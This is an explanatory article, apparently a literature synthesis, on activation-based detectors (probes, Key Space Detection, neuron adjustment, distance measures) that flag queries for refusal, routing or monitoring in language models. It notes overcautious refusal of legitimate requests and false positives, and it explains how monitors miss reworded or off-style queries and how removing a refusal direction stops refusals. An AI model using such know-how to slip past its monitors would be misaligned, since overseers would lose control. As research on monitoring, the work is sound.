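# Detecting targeted skills or topics in language model activations for routing and refusal

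## What does it mean to detect a skill or topic inside a language model?

A large language model turns the text of a query into long lists of numbers before it writes any reply. These numbers contain information about the query's general topic and the kind of work needed to answer it. A *detector* is any rule that uses these numbers to classify queries by whether they belong to a category the model's operator chose beforehand, such as Python coding, legal advice, or attacks on computer systems. A query in the chosen category is a *targeted query*. When the detector flags a query, the operator's system can decline to answer, send the query to another model, or record it for human review.

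### From text to activations

Suppose someone asks a language model for a tutorial for developers on finding and repairing flaws in login systems. The model splits the request into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token in a fixed table. The lists then go through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Nearly all current language models use this design, called the *transformer*.

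Every layer makes two additions to the list at each token. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each token by itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^l$ is the list for token $t$ after layer $l$, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward step. Because each layer only adds to what is already there, researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. The list at one token and one layer is an *activation*. In the models that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, examined, an activation holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A twenty-token query in a 32-layer model leaves 640 of them behind, so whoever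 builds a detector has to pick which to read. Many pick the last token. Attention reaches only backwards, and the last token is the one place that can have drawn on the whole query.

Some detectors instead read activations from inside the feed-forward step. This step multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ to return it to the original length. The list just before the second matrix, $\sigma(W_{\text{up}} z)$, is the *key vector*. Many newer models add a third matrix, $W_{\text{gate}}$, to control how much of each number gets through. The key vector is then $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}} z) \odot W_{\text{up}} z$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and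 Weng, 2025) presents Key Space Detection, a detector built on key vectors.

Layers encode different things at different depths. The usual account, which *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) repeats, is that early layers hold the surface form of the text, middle layers assemble its meaning and late layers determine what the task requires. This is only a rough guide. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) plotted activations for exam questions and found them grouped by school subject as early as layer 2, and also at layers 8 and 19. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive, but topic, at least, seems to become readable early.

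### Probes

The commonest detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that somebody trains on activations while the model itself stays frozen. To make one, a researcher collects queries with labels (targeted or not), runs them through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight for each number in it. For a new query with activation $x$ the score is then a weighted sum,

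$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

with $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a query lies. One can even skip the fitting: average the activations of the targeted queries, average those of the others, and take the difference as $w$.

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each of many layers of an image model and measured how well each one could name the object in the picture. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without changing the model. In one standard network, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. A later layer can't contain more information about the picture than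 the picture itself, so they explained the drop by saying that the network rearranges the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as raw computer code. Both contain the lion, but a person can quickly recognize it only in the photograph.

High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activation's values can recover the label, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

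### Thresholds and errors

A score becomes a decision once the operator sets a *threshold* and flags every query that scores above it. Two kinds of mistake follow. Take 10,000 imaginary queries, 100 of them targeted:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not targeted | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of untargeted queries that the detector flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The *false negative rate* is the share of targeted queries that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Even at a 1% false positive rate, more than half of the 179 flags in the table are wrong, because untargeted queries far outnumber targeted ones.

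Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen targeted query scores higher than a randomly chosen untargeted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most targeted queries when the false positive rate is kept low. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a harmfulness direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of twelve small models. The average AUROC was 0.982, and at a 1% false positive rate the direction caught 79.7% of harmful prompts. A dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test but caught only 30% at that false positive rate. In the table above, that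 would mean 70 misses instead of 20. The prompts were all clean, single English requests, so neither catch rate should be applied to live traffic.

The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless queries the test includes. Harmless queries that closely resemble targeted ones are called *hard negatives*. For example, XSTest, a public test set, pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on XSTest, then ran them on a different benchmark of prompts that sound harmful but are not. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model.

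### Topic, skill, intent and refusal

A probe will learn whatever separates its two sets of training examples, and those sets might differ in at least four ways. The *topic* is what a query is about, such as chemistry. The *skill* is what the model must do to answer it, such as solving an equation, which a question about mortgages may also require. The *intent* is what the answer is meant to be used for, especially whether it is meant for doing harm. *Refusal* is the model's tendency to decline, which is a property of the model rather than the query.

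*SafeDepth* (2026) pairs the developer's request for a tutorial on repairing login flaws with a request for one that teaches attackers to exploit the same flaws. The topic is identical and the skill is mostly the same, since explaining how to repair a flaw requires understanding how it works. Only the intent differs. Refusal may not track that difference, because an overcautious model might decline both requests and a permissive one might answer both. If an operator who wants to stop attackers trains a probe to distinguish security questions from cooking questions, the probe will detect the topic and flag both the developer and the attacker. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that cyber misuse is such a hard case partly because harmful requests look very much like valuable defensive ones, and somewhat like everyday coding.

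There is evidence that activations carry each of the four. For topic, *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the numbers in an activation spread at each layer for questions in mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. In several generative models, the spread followed a different pattern across layers for each subject, and these patterns held when the source and style of the questions changed.

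A skill is harder to define than a topic, and in practice researchers define it by example. For Li and colleagues, "Python coding" is whatever a set of short programming exercises has in common, and "maths" is a set of grade-school word problems. Still, there is some evidence that activations reflect more than subject matter. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted a compact vector for a task from a model that had just seen examples of it. Inserting the vector while the model processed unrelated text made it carry out the task. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sums to be worked out occupy a different region of activation space from sentences that merely contain numbers.

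In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared topic and skill directly. They had eight models solve 3,800 mathematics problems, then grouped the solutions twice, once by their words and once by measurements of the model's internal activity. Of the word-based groups, 82% were dominated by one textbook topic, compared with 37% of the activity-based groups. Most of the activity-based groups shared a method of solution, such as checking a finite list of cases. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) likewise found that probes identify the kind of reasoning step under way better than text-only classifiers do, by 0.04 to 0.10 in AUROC. Both results come from the model's written working, though. A detector that has to decide before the answer begins has only the query, and the method may not yet be settled.

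People most easily confuse intent with refusal, because models mostly refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing that direction stops it from refusing harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the direction represented harm by examining harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They read activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. At the end of the user's text, activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the end of the formatting tokens, activations clustered by whether the model refused.

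They then added a question to each prompt, asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations of a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The experiments cover only three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but later work agrees with their results. Llorente-Saguer found that removing the refusal direction from a model changed the AUROC of his harmfulness detector by no more than 0.003. In *SafeDepth*, 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. A detector can therefore catch harmful requests that the model would answer, provided its builder labelled the training examples by intent rather than only by whether the model refused them.

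Refusal is a poor label for another reason. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that models also decline when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do, and that these refusals have their own directions in the model's activations.

A probe may also learn to detect a prompt's wording, which nobody wants it to do. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) rewrote malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence pattern, turning a question about making a bomb into "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts.

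### What follows a flag

The simplest response to a flagged query is to decline it. Li and colleagues' system stops and prints "Your query is not valid." If the flag is wrong, someone with a legitimate question gets no answer, which happens 99 times in 10,000 queries in the table above.

The system can also route the query to another model. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues use activations to pick whichever of several models has the best record on similar questions. An operator worried about misuse might send flagged queries to a less capable *fallback model*. A user whose query is wrongly flagged then gets a worse answer, which is milder than a refusal but harder to notice because the user still gets a reply.

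Monitoring means logging the query for review or passing it to a slower, more careful classifier, as Kramár and colleagues do. A wrong flag wastes computation or a reviewer's time, and the user loses some privacy if a person reads the query. If the system only logs the query, even a correct flag does not stop the answer from going out. The right threshold therefore depends on how the system responds to a flag. An operator who only logs queries can tolerate many more wrong flags than one who refuses to answer them.

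### Why read activations at all

An operator could ask a second language model to judge every query, but Kramár and colleagues note that this might double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds far less computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. The model also processes the entire query before it produces its first new token, so the probe's score can be ready before the user sees any output. A simple text classifier would also be fast and need little computation, and whether a probe outperforms one depends a good deal on the topic and the test.

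Reading activations requires the model's weights or the cooperation of the company that runs it. A customer who receives only text through a paid service cannot do it, and outside auditors face the same obstacle. A probe is also trained on a particular model and may need retraining for later versions. Tsatsos moved probes unchanged from four base models to later versions built on them and lost at most 0.015 in AUROC. Llorente-Saguer got a worse result with one model family, Gemma-3. A direction from the base model, applied to the chat version, had an AUROC only 0.057 below that of a newly fitted direction, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the new one.

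## Do queries that need the same skill fall in the same region of activation space?

A detector can pick out Python questions only if their activations lie close together and apart from those of other queries. Li and colleagues found this pattern in a model's feed-forward layers, where Python exercises from one benchmark and school maths problems from another formed separate clusters. Their filter based on this finding, Key Space Detection, blocks any query whose activations fall in the chosen cluster. It also catches most new questions from the same benchmarks. It is much less certain that the filter detects the skill itself, because the two benchmarks also differ in wording and format.

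### The key space of a feed-forward layer

Key Space Detection reads key vectors, the lists of numbers inside a feed-forward layer just before the output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$. Each number in a key vector belongs to one *neuron*. The word "key" comes from viewing the layer as a memory, where the neuron activations are the key and the layer's output is the value it retrieves. A neuron's *pre-activation* is the number that goes into its non-linear function $\sigma$, which is an entry of $W_{\text{up}} z$ in older models and of $W_{\text{gate}} z$ in models with a gate.

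Each layer has its own key space, with one dimension per neuron. Li and colleagues examined neuron 13,366 in one layer of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, so that layer's key space has more than 13,000 dimensions.

### Two clusters in Llama-3-8B

For the clustering experiment they used Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The maths queries were the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The Python queries were the training questions of MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises. Li and colleagues ran every question through the model and saved the key vector at its last token in each feed-forward layer. For each neuron $i$ they calculated the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $s_i$ over the maths questions, and used them to draw a box:

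$$\mu_i - \alpha s_i < v_i < \mu_i + \alpha s_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

A query with key vector $v$ is inside the box only if every neuron is in range. The width $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations allowed on each side of the mean and is the same for all neurons. Li and colleagues call the box a hypercube, although its sides have different lengths.

They widened the maths box in the last layer from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 30$ standard deviations and counted the questions inside. At 15, the box held nearly all the maths questions. It held no Python questions until it was wider than 20, when it began to include a few.

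Li and colleagues also measured, at each layer, the volume of the smallest box that contained all the questions of one kind, and found that it generally shrank in deeper layers. The distance between the maths mean and the Python mean gradually grew with depth, apart from high peaks in the first and last layers. In most layers the cosine distance between the two means was around 1, so they pointed in roughly perpendicular directions. These results suggest that deeper layers separate the two kinds of question better.

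However, the volumes exaggerate the change, because in 13,000 dimensions, making every side of a box 1% shorter divides its volume by about $10^{57}$. Smaller activations overall would also shrink the box, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the means moved apart at the same time. Li and colleagues ran the box test on the last layer, which is also one of the two layers with unusually distant means, so the gap between 15 and 20 might be narrower or absent in the middle of the model.

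Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found subject-specific patterns, which provide some independent support for the clustering. They measured the spread among the numbers within one activation, whereas the box reflects how much each neuron varies from one query to another. Their finding that spread generally rises with depth therefore doesn't contradict the shrinking box.

### Key Space Detection step by step

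To turn the cluster into a filter, an operator needs only a *forget set*, a collection of example queries for the skill to be blocked.

1. Run each query in the forget set through the model once and save its key vector.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each neuron, and choose a width $\alpha$. Together these define the box.
3. When a user's query arrives, compare each entry of its key vector with the range for that neuron.
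4. If every entry is in range, stop generating and replace the output with "Your query is not valid."
5. Otherwise produce the next token and check again.

The filter first checks the last token of the query, the position that also supplied the examples for the box. It then checks the tokens of the answer, so it can interrupt a reply and replace what the model has written so far. Li and colleagues state the algorithm for any layer, but in their analysis of the computation required, it checks only the last feed-forward layer. Setting up their methods on Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on one V100, an older graphics processor.

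For example, suppose the forget set's activations on three neurons have mean $(0.2,\ 1.0,\ -0.1)$ and standard deviations $(0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.05)$, and the operator sets $\alpha = 2$. The box then spans 0.0 to 0.4 for the first neuron, 0.6 to 1.4 for the second and −0.2 to 0.0 for the third. A query at $(0.3,\ 1.2,\ -0.05)$ is inside the box, so the filter blocks it. A query at $(0.3,\ 1.2,\ 0.1)$ differs only in the third neuron, but 0.1 is outside that neuron's range, so the model answers as usual.

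On the second query, the third neuron's activation is four standard deviations from its mean. To catch the query, the operator would have to raise $\alpha$ above 4, which would more than double the range for the other two neurons.

### Why the box has to be so wide

Fifteen standard deviations is a long way from the mean for a single neuron. If the neuron's activation follows a bell curve, about 95% of its values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and fewer than one in a million lie beyond five. But a query has to be in range for every neuron at once. If 13,000 independent neurons are each in range 95.4% of the time, the chance that all of them are in range is $0.954^{13{,}000}$, or less than $10^{-260}$, so a box that extends only two standard deviations on each side of the mean would be empty in practice.

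For the box to hold 99% of the forget set, each neuron can be out of range only about once in 1.3 million queries. If each neuron's activations followed a bell curve, this would require a width of about 5, so the number of neurons explains only part of the width. The rest probably comes from the shape of the distributions. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) studies activations in Llama-3-8B and other models. Its plots show that values inside the feed-forward block roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a bell curve. *Prox* (2026) reports the same shape in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, specifically for the vector that enters $W_{\text{down}}$, where most entries are negligible and a small fraction are large.

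Laplace-distributed neurons would need a width of about 10. The observed width is 15, so some neurons probably have even longer tails. This is plausible because the gate multiplies two numbers, and the product is very large when both are fairly large. The estimate is rough because neurons are not independent and both papers plot the values of a whole layer, not of each neuron.

The same geometry explains why such a wide box can still exclude every Python question. A query falls outside the box if even one neuron is out of range. If a neuron stays near zero on all the maths questions, its standard deviation is tiny, and even a modest value on a Python question can lie dozens of standard deviations from the mean. The box is therefore very unlikely to catch an unrelated query by accident. But a maths question in an unfamiliar style could fall outside it just as easily, if it activates a single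 neuron that no question in the forget set activated.

### Two methods that change the model instead

Key Space Detection does not change the model's computation. Li and colleagues compared it with two methods that try to remove the skill by altering neurons: Neuron Adjust, which they also developed, and the older Selective Pruning.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced Selective Pruning. It needs a forget set and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what the model should still do well. The importance of a neuron to a dataset is the average size of its activation there, ignoring the sign. Each neuron then gets the score

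$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{importance to the forget set}}{\text{importance to the retain set} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. The method deletes the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero, recalculates the scores and repeats. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part.

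The experiment removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at each step. In OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. Limiting the loss on general text to 5% reduced the achievable cut on code to about 35%. Separating Python from code in general was harder than separating code from ordinary text.

Neuron Adjust changes the values of some neurons while the model runs, without deleting any. Li and colleagues developed it after examining individual neurons in Gemma-2B. They recorded which tokens activated two of these neurons and asked GPT-4 to sort the tokens into categories. Both neurons responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and parentheses, but they also activated positively on numbers, so deleting them would probably damage more than coding. The same neuron might, however, take different values during different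 kinds of tasks. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) supports this for a small share of neurons, whose activation distributions differed clearly depending on the skill a text required.

Neuron Adjust describes each neuron's pre-activations with two bell curves, one for the forget set with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $s_f$, and one for the retain set with mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $s_r$. When the neuron has a pre-activation $v$ during use, the method calculates how likely $v$ is under each curve. If the retain curve fits better, $v$ stays as it is. If the forget curve fits better, the method may replace $v$ with

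$$v' = \mu_r - \frac{s_r}{s_f}(v - \mu_f)$$

This moves the value to the matching place on the retain curve and then reflects it to the other side of the mean, which Li and colleagues intend as a penalty. The method makes this replacement with probability $p_f/(p_f + p_r)$, where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the likelihoods of $v$ under the forget and retain curves. Suppose the forget curve has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the retain curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $v$ is 2.5. The value is one standard deviation above the forget mean, so the method has about a 97% chance of changing it to −1, one standard deviation below the retain mean.

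In the maths and coding tests, Li and colleagues adjusted only the 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of neurons whose two means differed most. A history question could still give some of these neurons values typical of coding, and the method would then alter them. Key Space Detection would ignore the question unless all the neurons it checks were in range.

### Results on maths, code and languages

Li and colleagues tested the three methods on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They built the filters from the training questions of GSM8K or MBPP, then measured accuracy on the test questions of both. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to see whether the models kept their general knowledge.

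For most tasks, Key Space Detection cut accuracy on the targeted skill by more than 80% of its original value, while accuracy on the other skill and MMLU each fell by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust removed more of the targeted skill as it changed more neurons. It barely reduced MMLU accuracy, though Python accuracy fell slightly when maths was the target. Selective Pruning could remove maths and keep Python, but it could not remove Python and keep maths, because the models produced nonsense after losing one neuron in ten thousand.

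Li and colleagues suggest that maths and coding share neurons, so that deleting coding neurons breaks both. But shared neurons may not explain such a sudden collapse, because Pochinkov and Schoots saw a fairly gradual decline while removing hundreds of times as many neurons at each step. Pochinkov and Schoots used different models and retained general text instead of maths, and either difference might have affected the result.

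Li and colleagues also tested languages, using MLQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark in English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. They built one filter per language from its reading passages, again on Llama-3-8B, and raised the share of neurons that Neuron Adjust changes to 5%. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but targeting any of the other four also hurt at least one language it was meant to spare. Key Space Detection was more selective. Their project page reports that for most languages it cut performance in the targeted language by more than 60% and in the others by less than 12%. With either method, MMLU scores fell by less than 5%.

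The language results are weaker than those for maths and code, even though the task is arguably easier, since software can tell Arabic from Chinese by the script, without a language model. One possible reason for the missed queries is that the boxes came from reading passages, while the test prompts also contained questions.

An operator can block several skills by adding one box for each and refusing any query that falls inside a box. The computation needed for the check grows in proportion to the number of skills. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested blocking maths and Python together on Llama-3-70B. MBPP+ in the table is a version of MBPP that runs 35 times as many tests on the model's code.

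| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy with both boxes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 8.1% | 83% |
| MBPP | 61.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MBPP+ | 51.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MMLU | 64.9% | 64.8% | 0.2% |

### How to read a "performance drop"

When Key Space Detection lowers performance, the filter has blocked questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The model itself is as good at Python as before, and anyone who switches off the filter gets the skill back. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as "unlearning". *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping models from reproducing memorized code, defines the term by the model's behaviour while the intervention is active.

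The accuracy figures can still be used to estimate detection rates. If the maths questions that escaped the box were as difficult as the rest, an accuracy of 8.1% instead of 47.5% means that about 17% of maths questions escaped, which is the false negative rate. The same calculation for Python gives less than 1%. None of these questions were used to fit the boxes, so the clusters are more than an accident of the training examples. The extra tests in MBPP+ add no information about detection, because they check the code that a model writes, and a blocked query produces no code.

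The losses on other skills correspond to false positives, so a 10% limit allows the filter to refuse nearly one in ten legitimate coding questions while it blocks maths. Few services could accept that rate. On MMLU the double filter blocked almost nothing, which spares users false refusals but weakens the claim that the boxes capture skills. MMLU includes elementary mathematics and computer science, and a box that contained arithmetic in general should have caught some of those questions. The box may instead have contained arithmetic in the style of GSM8K.

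Pochinkov and Schoots similarly question whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of how to code or only its ability to handle prompts in the format code usually comes in.

### How much depended on the experimenters' choices

The clustering test used the same training questions to draw the maths box and to count how many maths questions it held. This matters more for small sets, because in any set of $n$ numbers none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. MBPP has only 374 training questions, which puts the limit at 19.3, so a Python box extending 20 standard deviations from the mean would contain all of its own examples even if they did not cluster. GSM8K has thousands of training questions and a much higher limit, so its result at 15 standard deviations is a real finding. The accuracy drops on test questions are better evidence for both skills.

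Li and colleagues chose the width by hand, setting $\alpha$ so that Key Space Detection would match or exceed the best forgetting that Neuron Adjust achieved. The high forgetting is therefore partly a result of this tuning, and the more meaningful result is how little the other skills lost at that width. They describe no separate set of queries for choosing $\alpha$ and acknowledge that they have no efficient, automatic way to find the best value. The gap between 15 and 20 was visible because the experiment had only one other kind of query to exclude. Choosing $\alpha$ would be harder for the operator of a public service, which receives many kinds.

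They also ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. This may make every method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use, and it hides how much the results vary.

Shan and colleagues set a threshold more systematically. Their detector decides, at each token, whether a model is about to reproduce particular programs from its training data. They test a fixed list of thresholds and intervention strengths on data not used to build the detector. They discard any combination that disturbs other code beyond a preset limit and keep the remaining one that suppresses the target code most. In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, scores for reproducing the target code fell by 97% to 99%. The models solved at most two fewer problems on one coding benchmark and at most six fewer on another. Recognizing 300 memorized programs is a narrower task than recognizing a skill,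 but the same calibration procedure would work for a box.

### Where a box fits badly

A box is also a crude shape. Li and colleagues say that Key Space Detection, unlike Neuron Adjust, accounts for correlations among neurons. It requires all the neurons to be in range together, but it sets each range separately. If two neurons always rise and fall together on maths questions, the real cluster is a thin diagonal strip, yet the box also includes the corners where one neuron is high and the other low, where no maths question lands. The detector that Shan and colleagues use does account for how the numbers in an activation vary together. They point out that two groups can have clearly different means while many of their individual members still overlap.

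Li and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a cluster may not be convex. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a box but not in a crescent. The box around a crescent-shaped cluster also covers the hollow, so the filter will block unrelated queries that fall there. Their guarantee that the filter never affects queries outside the box is true by construction, but it doesn't protect harmless queries inside the box.

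Queries are harder to sort by skill when the skills depend on each other. A request for a Python function that calculates compound interest needs both coding and arithmetic, so it is unclear which skill's region it should fall in, or whether an operator who blocks maths should refuse it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance to arithmetic in three forms: symbols, code and word problems. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when lower-ranked neurons were included. The model apparently uses a small core of shared neurons for arithmetic in all three forms, which would make it hard to remove arithmetic from word problems while keeping it in code.

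However, *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025), a later study of unlearning, found little overlap between weight changes trained on coding data and those trained on the data to be retained. Their similarity score was about 0.04, while the paper's formula would give about 0.35 for identical sets of directions. Small overlap in the weights might allow someone to remove one skill without much damage to the other, but it wouldn't show where a mixed query lands in key space.

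Li and colleagues did not test mixed queries. The limitations they list include dependent skills and the need for a dataset that represents the skill. Both would matter for blocking a skill like offensive cybersecurity, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and no benchmark covers all the ways people might ask for it.

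## Which boundary separates a topic best, and does it track the skill or the wording?

The box in Key Space Detection sets a separate range for each neuron, so it ignores how neurons vary together. Most other detectors either draw a flat boundary between targeted and untargeted queries or measure how far a query lies from known targeted ones. The choice between these two methods seems to matter less than the choice of training examples. Wang and colleagues fitted three kinds of classifier to the activations of Gemma-3-4b. All three correctly classified 99% of new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but only 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites, such as "How to make a bread".

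### Flat boundaries

The simplest detector uses the difference between two averages. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation of the targeted examples and $\mu_0$ the average of the others, the direction is

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and the threshold is often the score halfway between the two averages. Averages are fairly stable even with a few dozen examples of each kind. The weakness of this *mean-difference* detector is that it takes no account of spread. If one number in the activation varies widely for reasons unrelated to the topic, all that variation goes into the score.

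The *linear discriminant* corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to noisy activation dimensions. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that this reduces to the plain mean difference when activations spread equally in every direction.

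Suppose an activation held only two numbers. Targeted queries average (1, 1) and other queries average (0, 0). In both groups the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated. The mean-difference direction is (1, 1), and the discriminant direction is (1, 1/9). Dividing the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores gives

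$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{1+9}} \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1+1/9}{\sqrt{1+9/81}} \approx 1.05$$

for the two directions. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of $d$ standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The discriminant therefore raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.77 with the same data.

In a real model, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. To address this, *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors a model's activations during text generation, first projects the activations onto the few directions in which they vary most, then pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one (shrinkage). *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reduces activations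 to 64 dimensions before fitting its probes, for the same reason.

*Logistic regression* avoids the covariance matrix. It turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+b)})$, and searches for the weights that best fit the labels. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, use the standard version, which minimizes

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i+b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

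where $y_i$ is 1 for a targeted example and −1 for any other. The first term is large when examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second keeps the weights small. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the fitted direction can separate two groups better than the line between their averages.

The same flexibility lets logistic regression fit accidental patterns in the training set. Choo and colleagues had 1,600 training queries and, for one model, 4,096 weights. With more weights than examples, a flat boundary can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only new examples show whether it has learned anything. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorization, shuffled the labels before training and got 49% accuracy on held-out examples, no better than guessing. The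 mean difference has less freedom to fit accidental patterns, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that it holds up better than logistic regression when the data change.

### Distance from known examples

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a query lies from the average of the targeted examples, in units of their own spread:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1)}$$

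In the two-number example, the queries (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both 3 units from (1, 1) in plain distance. But 3 units is one standard deviation for the second number and three for the first, so the Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3. With a threshold of 2, a detector flags (1, 4) but not (4, 1).

An operator can fit this detector to targeted examples alone, as *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) does with the queries a chatbot should handle. But the formula assumes that the activations form a single rounded cloud. *Rainproof* (2022) plotted activations from translation models and found several clusters, with the average lying among them. If legal queries formed one cluster for tenancy disputes and another for criminal charges, the average might fall in an empty space between them, and the detector would rate any query there as typical of legal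 advice, whatever it was about.

Distance also depends on how unusual a query is in general. An oddly formatted legal question may be far from the legal average only because it is far from all ordinary text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) uses a *relative* distance, which is the distance to the target data minus the distance to background data. In a topic detector, the background data would be a broad sample of unlabeled queries.

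A *nearest-neighbour* detector makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. It stores the training activations and finds the $k$ closest to the new query. The score can be the distance to the $k$-th nearest targeted example, or the share of targeted examples among the $k$ nearest of both kinds. The detector can therefore recognise legal queries even if they form two separate clusters. But it needs stored examples close to every kind of query it should catch, and activation values unrelated to the topic can dominate the distances. With 10,000 stored examples of 4,096 numbers each, a simple search takes about 41 million multiplications per query, compared with 4,096 for a probe.

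A cheaper relative stores only the two averages and flags a query if its activation points more nearly towards the targeted one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes the score as

$$\cos(x, \mu_1) - \cos(x, \mu_0)$$

where the cosine of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Condition vectors, which decide when to make a model refuse, also rely on cosines.

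### Queries unlike any training example

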